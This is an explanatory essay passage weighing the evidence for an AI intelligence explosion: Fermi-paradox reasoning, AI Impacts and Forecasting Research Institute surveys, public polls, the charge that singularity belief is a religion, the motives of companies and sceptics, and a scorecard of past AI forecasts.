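If we were sure that the Galaxy was full of civilisations and that a singularity would be visible, the silence would be very strong evidence against a singularity. It is fairly weak evidence if we accept Sandberg and colleagues' estimate of a 52% chance that we are alone in the Galaxy. Someone who began 90% confident that a singularity will happen would still be 82% confident, even if singularities were always visible.

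Sandberg and colleagues reach a similar result for the survival of civilisations. In their model, the silence cuts the median estimate for the origin of life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but reduces the median lifetime of a civilisation by at most a factor of about two. The silence mainly affects the quantity we know least about. This would change if scientists narrowed the uncertainty about the steps behind us to less than seven powers of ten. Hanson therefore thinks discovering extraterrestrial life would probably be bad news. If life had started separately on Mars, the difficulty of starting life would be a weaker explanation for an empty galaxy, and a barrier ahead of us would become more likely.

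The silence is much stronger evidence against a singularity under the self-indication assumption, which holds that people should favour theories on which more observers like themselves exist. If a crowded galaxy has a thousand civilisations at our stage, the assumption multiplies the odds of a crowded galaxy by a thousand. In the example with four possibilities, the chance that singularities are usual and visible drops to about 0.1%. *SIA says AI is no big threat* uses the assumption to argue that an AI explosion big enough to reshape the universe is very unlikely. Critics object that the assumption would let someone conclude that the universe is crowded without looking at it.

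### The chance of contact

The silence is stronger evidence against contact, though how strong depends on whether civilisations can spread. Sandberg and colleagues find that the failure to detect signals from nearby stars raises the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy only from 52% to between 53% and 57%. If civilisations can settle other stars and usually stay there, the absence of settlers here raises it to 99.6%. The 1% chance of contact in the earlier probability example would then be too high, because the chance that the Galaxy contained anyone to meet would be only about 0.4%.

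If civilisations never leave home, the silence hardly lowers the chance that they exist, but they are likely to be far away. Sandberg and colleagues calculate, from published estimates more optimistic than their own, a 50% chance that the nearest detectable civilisation is within about 3,300 light years. At that distance, sending a question and receiving an answer would take about 6,500 years.

The civilisations that could teach us most are also the ones whose absence is most informative, because a neighbour that had passed through a singularity millions of years ago would have had the means and the time to reach us. It could still have left something small that we haven't noticed. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits for old probes, since few people have looked, and a careful search that found nothing would be better evidence than the lack of radio signals.

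## Who believes it, and do their motives matter?

Most people make up their minds about a singularity by what experts believe, or by what they suspect the experts want, rather than by estimating r or counting galaxies. Surveys can show what experts believe, but many cover only when human-level AI will arrive. Someone can expect it by 2040 and still doubt that progress would then explode, so a useful survey has to include both questions.

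### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, inviting people who had recently published in leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 round (738 respondents, 17% of those invited) and the 2023 round (2,778 respondents, 15%).

Survey respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be possible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than human-level AI. In 2016 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

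Some respondents also answer one of three questions about what would follow if such machines existed, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In the most direct question, respondents rate how likely it is that an argument is broadly correct. The argument is that if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 the median answer was "about even chance" (41% to 60%), and most respondents chose that band or a higher one.

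The other two questions are about how likely certain changes are within two years and within thirty. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the medians, each based on 213 to 386 answers.

| Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Technological progress is dramatically faster within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
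| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than people at all professions within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The typical respondent thinks a sudden explosion is possible but unlikely, and expects much faster progress within thirty years. Giving the argument an "even chance" of being right is a weaker endorsement than it looks, because the claim is only that the loop *could* make progress ten times faster.

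These answers hardly changed in seven years, even though ChatGPT appeared in between and the date by which respondents expected the machines moved 14 years closer. One explanation is that AI contributed very little to AI research before 2025, so researchers had learned a lot about what AI could do but almost nothing about how it might speed up that research. Another is that most respondents were giving a first impression, as only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI.

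The wording also greatly affects the dates. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date was 2047 for automating all *tasks* but 2116 for automating all *occupations*. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the all-tasks date 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. None of these dates can be relied on to within a decade.

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before any of the measurements of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the survey, reports that 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies (10%), of which 1,580 were usable. Respondents now gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the equivalent date for all occupations was 2098. Researchers at the leading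 AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its list of invitees.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a much smaller and more recent survey, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers online in the first nine days of October 2026. The survey defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue with little human involvement. About 26% said this already existed, 21% expected it within two years, 35% in three to 25 years, and 3% never. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the 26% figure would have a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, and Playtech gives no response rate. The definition also doesn't require improvement to speed up, so someone could accept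 that self-improvement exists and still expect it to stall.

### Forecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, and compares their answers with those of the public and of "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The definition of AGI is demanding, because AI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

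The panel came closest to addressing the explosion question in 2025. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario by 2030, in which AI shrinks years of research into days or weeks. A commenter on the announcement argued that this summary misreports the answers. Even if the 23% figure is accurate, the average expert still thought slower progress more likely.

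Public polls cover different questions, such as whether AI development should pause. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports a poll that Public First conducted for Politico in September 2026, with more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Depending on the country, 45% to 51% agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that work on more powerful systems should pause, while 31% to 40% wanted the work to continue. On average, 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

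None of this shows that the public expects a singularity. People may want a pause because they fear for their jobs or distrust the companies. The public also expects slower progress than specialists do. In the institute's survey, the median member of the public thought AI would reliably complete eight-hour software tasks by 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

Worry is a poor guide to belief among researchers too. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports another survey, in which only 3% of researchers named out-of-control AI that threatens human existence when asked an open question about what worried them most. Yet in the latest AI Impacts survey, half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. These results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster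 has a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

### Is it a religion?

Some believers have formed a movement. Kurzweil used the word "Singularitarian" for someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, which held annual Singularity Summits from 2006.

The science writer John Horgan spoke at the 2008 summit as what he calls the token sceptic. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls debating Kurzweil in front of hundreds of "true believers". He thinks these people are too clever to worship God and so worship technology, which they expect to let them live forever. Erik Sofge made a similar charge about a decade earlier in Popular Science's *The End Is A.I.*, calling the singularity the "rapture for nerds". He pointed out that the science fiction writer who proposed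 the singularity had, like a prophet quoting scripture, backed up his case with science fiction stories.

A forecast can sound like prophecy, or come from a novel, and still be correct. Kurzweil's does sound like prophecy, because he hopes to escape death, expects the present age to end, and has named the year. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, worked out the idea of a nuclear chain reaction the following year, and later helped to start the American bomb project. Someone who dismissed atomic bombs in 1935 because the idea came from a novel would have been wrong.

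Sofge's better argument is that believers had no evidence and ignored the deadlines they had missed. This was largely fair when he wrote. He quoted Ramez Naam, who said that AI was not moving towards general ability and that engineers were "just building better and better specialized systems". Naam's description is no longer true, and the measurements of AI research at Anthropic are a kind of evidence that nobody had then. They may not be enough to establish an explosion, but the belief is not a matter of faith when people use measurements to argue over it.

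A better test of whether a belief works like a religion is what its believers do when events contradict it. The AI Futures Project publishes its dates and revises them when it gets new data. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came after 2030, so there is a clear way to show that he was wrong. If it hasn't arrived by 2031 and his followers simply replace 2030 with 2060, they will deserve Sofge's criticism.

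The movement has also split in a way that calling it a religion does not explain. The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence. Its members still think an intelligence explosion is possible, but they expect it to kill everyone rather than save them.

Horgan also offers evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He says there have been no breakthroughs against cancer or mental illness since 2008, and that nobody has explained how brains produce minds. He overstates the lack of progress on cancer, because the immune therapies that reached patients from 2011 have given many people with advanced melanoma years of extra life. But he is right that fast progress in computing has not produced equally fast progress in medicine, and this is a better reason to doubt a singularity than anything he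 says about cults.

### Does it sell AI?

Horgan used to find the singularity funny and now finds it frightening, partly because some of the world's richest men believe in a version of it. He thinks they want money and power, and that talk of a glorious future distracts people from the pollution, surveillance and job losses that AI causes now. A company that needs billions of dollars from investors gains if they think it is about to build the most important machine in history.

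Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that company leaders predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, well ahead of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. Views also differ among researchers. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading AI companies. They had invited 182 people, many of them found through papers on self-improving AI or through personal contacts, so the interviews are a poor guide to how common each view is.

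Commercial interest could explain the gap between companies and universities, but so could two other things. People who expect an explosion have more reason to join an AI company, which would make company researchers' agreement weaker evidence, because they would have believed it anyway. Company researchers also see unreleased models that academics cannot test, which would make their views more reliable than those of outsiders. METR's investigation supports this explanation to some extent, since outsiders became more confident of an acceleration after seeing Anthropic's private data.

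Financial interest is also a poor predictor of what any one person will say. Jensen Huang's company earns more from the AI boom than almost any other, yet he dismissed talk of the singularity as made up.

### When a motive should count

A motive cannot make a claim false, because whether AI research speeds up does not depend on who hopes it will. But it can make a person's word worth less. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to an intelligence explosion within ten years, and then hears a prediction from one of two people:

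- An independent expert, who would predict an explosion 80% of the time if one were coming and 20% of the time if it were not.
- A company director with shares to sell, who would predict one 99% of the time if it were coming and 90% of the time if it were not.

The table shows how likely the listener should think an explosion is afterwards.

| Speaker | Predicts an explosion | Says there will be none |
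|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 63% | 10% |
| Company director | 32% | 4% |

The director's prediction is almost no evidence of an explosion, since he would probably have made it anyway. But it doesn't push the figure below 30%. People who respond "he would say that, wouldn't he?" should go back to what they thought before he spoke, not conclude that there will be no explosion. If the director instead says there will be no explosion, the listener should take more notice of him than of the independent expert, because he has so little reason to say it.

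Statements that go against the speaker's interests therefore deserve extra attention. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports that a researcher left Anthropic in September with a warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. Someone who gives up such a job is unlikely to be trying to sell AI. His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, though sincere people are often wrong.

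Motives matter only when people have to take someone's word for something. Anyone can check Good's argument or the growth formula without knowing who wrote it, but nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's index. Anthropic has an interest in looking fast, which is a good reason to want independent evaluators.

The same suspicion could apply to the AI Impacts surveys, whose funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also pay for a lot of work on the dangers of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that surveys of this kind may attract researchers who are especially optimistic about their field. The sensible response is to look at the method. Grace and colleagues gave few hints about the subject in the invitation, paid people to take part, and compared those who answered with those who did not. They found no bias large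 enough to change the results much. The low response rate still leaves some doubt, though that doubt is unrelated to the funding.

### Sceptics have motives too

Seth Baum, who also worked on the study of contact with extraterrestrials, argued in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018) that scepticism could also have a commercial motive. Governments have less reason to regulate a danger that experts dispute, so a large AI company could profit by encouraging doubt about superintelligence, as tobacco companies did for decades about the evidence that smoking causes cancer. Baum thought most of the scepticism he saw in 2018 was honest, but warned that companies might use it later.

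In the example of the company director, the motive may depend on the audience. A company may want to tell investors that superintelligence is close and lawmakers that it is far off. Its public statements deserve more trust if it tells both groups the same thing.

The politics of 2026 have made arguments about motive more common. In October, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *AI #189* that opponents of AI safety were relying mainly on personal attacks against anyone connected with it. He is on one side of that dispute, but anyone can check whether a particular reply addresses the evidence or only the person.

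Yampolskiy has suggested a more personal motive, that some people reject the idea because it makes them uncomfortable. Alan Turing described this reaction in 1950 as the "heads in the sand" objection to thinking machines. He expected it to be especially strong among intellectuals, because he thought they valued thinking most highly and based their belief in human superiority on it.

In the surveys, researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This is weak evidence that discomfort keeps the others from thinking about the risks, because it would also happen if worried people simply spent more time on the subject. Fear can also have the opposite effect and make a frightening future seem more likely than it is.

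Reputation probably affects both sides more than either admits. Kurzweil has defended his prediction of a singularity in 2045 for more than twenty years. Horgan became well known in 1996 for *The End of Science*, which argued that the great discoveries were mostly over, and he still writes that the limits of science are "as evident as ever". Each would find it embarrassing to change his mind, so neither man's confidence is much evidence that he is right.

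### Whose forecasts came true?

A forecaster's record is better evidence than their motives. Sofge collected some of the worst early forecasts of AI, and Todd (2026) scored more recent ones in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1957: a computer will beat the world chess champion by 1967 | It happened in 1997 |
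| Simon, 1965: machines will do any human work within twenty years | They still cannot |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970: human-level AI in three to eight years | It did not arrive |
| Vinge, 1993: the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Nobody had it by 2023 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic will have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | They passed $100 billion by July |
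| Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel: AI will succeed 80% of the time on three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | It did so in April |
| Todd, 2025: AI will score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |

The forecasts in the first four rows were too early, and those in the last three were too late. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18. If that is right, commercial interest has usually distorted leaders' dates by a year at most, much less than Horgan's criticism would suggest.

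Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians have yet to confirm it, but Claude has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few who predicted such progress. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

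The same survey shows how loosely people hold these opinions. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing *every* task better than humans by 2042, twelve years before the median date for solving one famous problem. Different questions went to different people, which may explain some of the gap, but the two dates cannot both be good forecasts.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and finding that progress was faster than expected supports that view. In his favour, he scores his own forecasts too, and admits that he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. The panel behind a five-yearly study of AI based at Stanford University reached a similar conclusion about progress. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports the panel's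 finding that few people predicted five years ago where AI would be today.

But experts have not always been too cautious. AI Impacts asked researchers about the same 18 tasks in 2016, 2022 and 2023. For 15 of them, researchers gave later dates in the later surveys, apparently because they had decided that their first forecasts were too optimistic. Forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

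The complaint that the predicted date of human-level AI keeps slipping is true of the twentieth century, but not of the last ten years. If the date were still slipping, the expected wait would have stayed about the same. Instead, researchers in AI Impacts' survey expected to wait 45 years in 2016 for an even chance of machines that could do everything, and 18 years by the end of 2024. More than a decade ago, Müller and Bostrom asked a different group of experts a similar question for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and the median answer was between 2040 and 2050. These experts also expected superintelligence to follow within thirty years, which is slower than in most versions of an intelligence explosion.

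Nearly all of these forecasts concern what AI can do or how much money it makes. Nobody has a record of predicting intelligence explosions, because there has never been one. The closest case is the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in autumn 2026, and specialists underestimated that as well. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who now expects an explosion in 2027, had thought that acceleration very unlikely.
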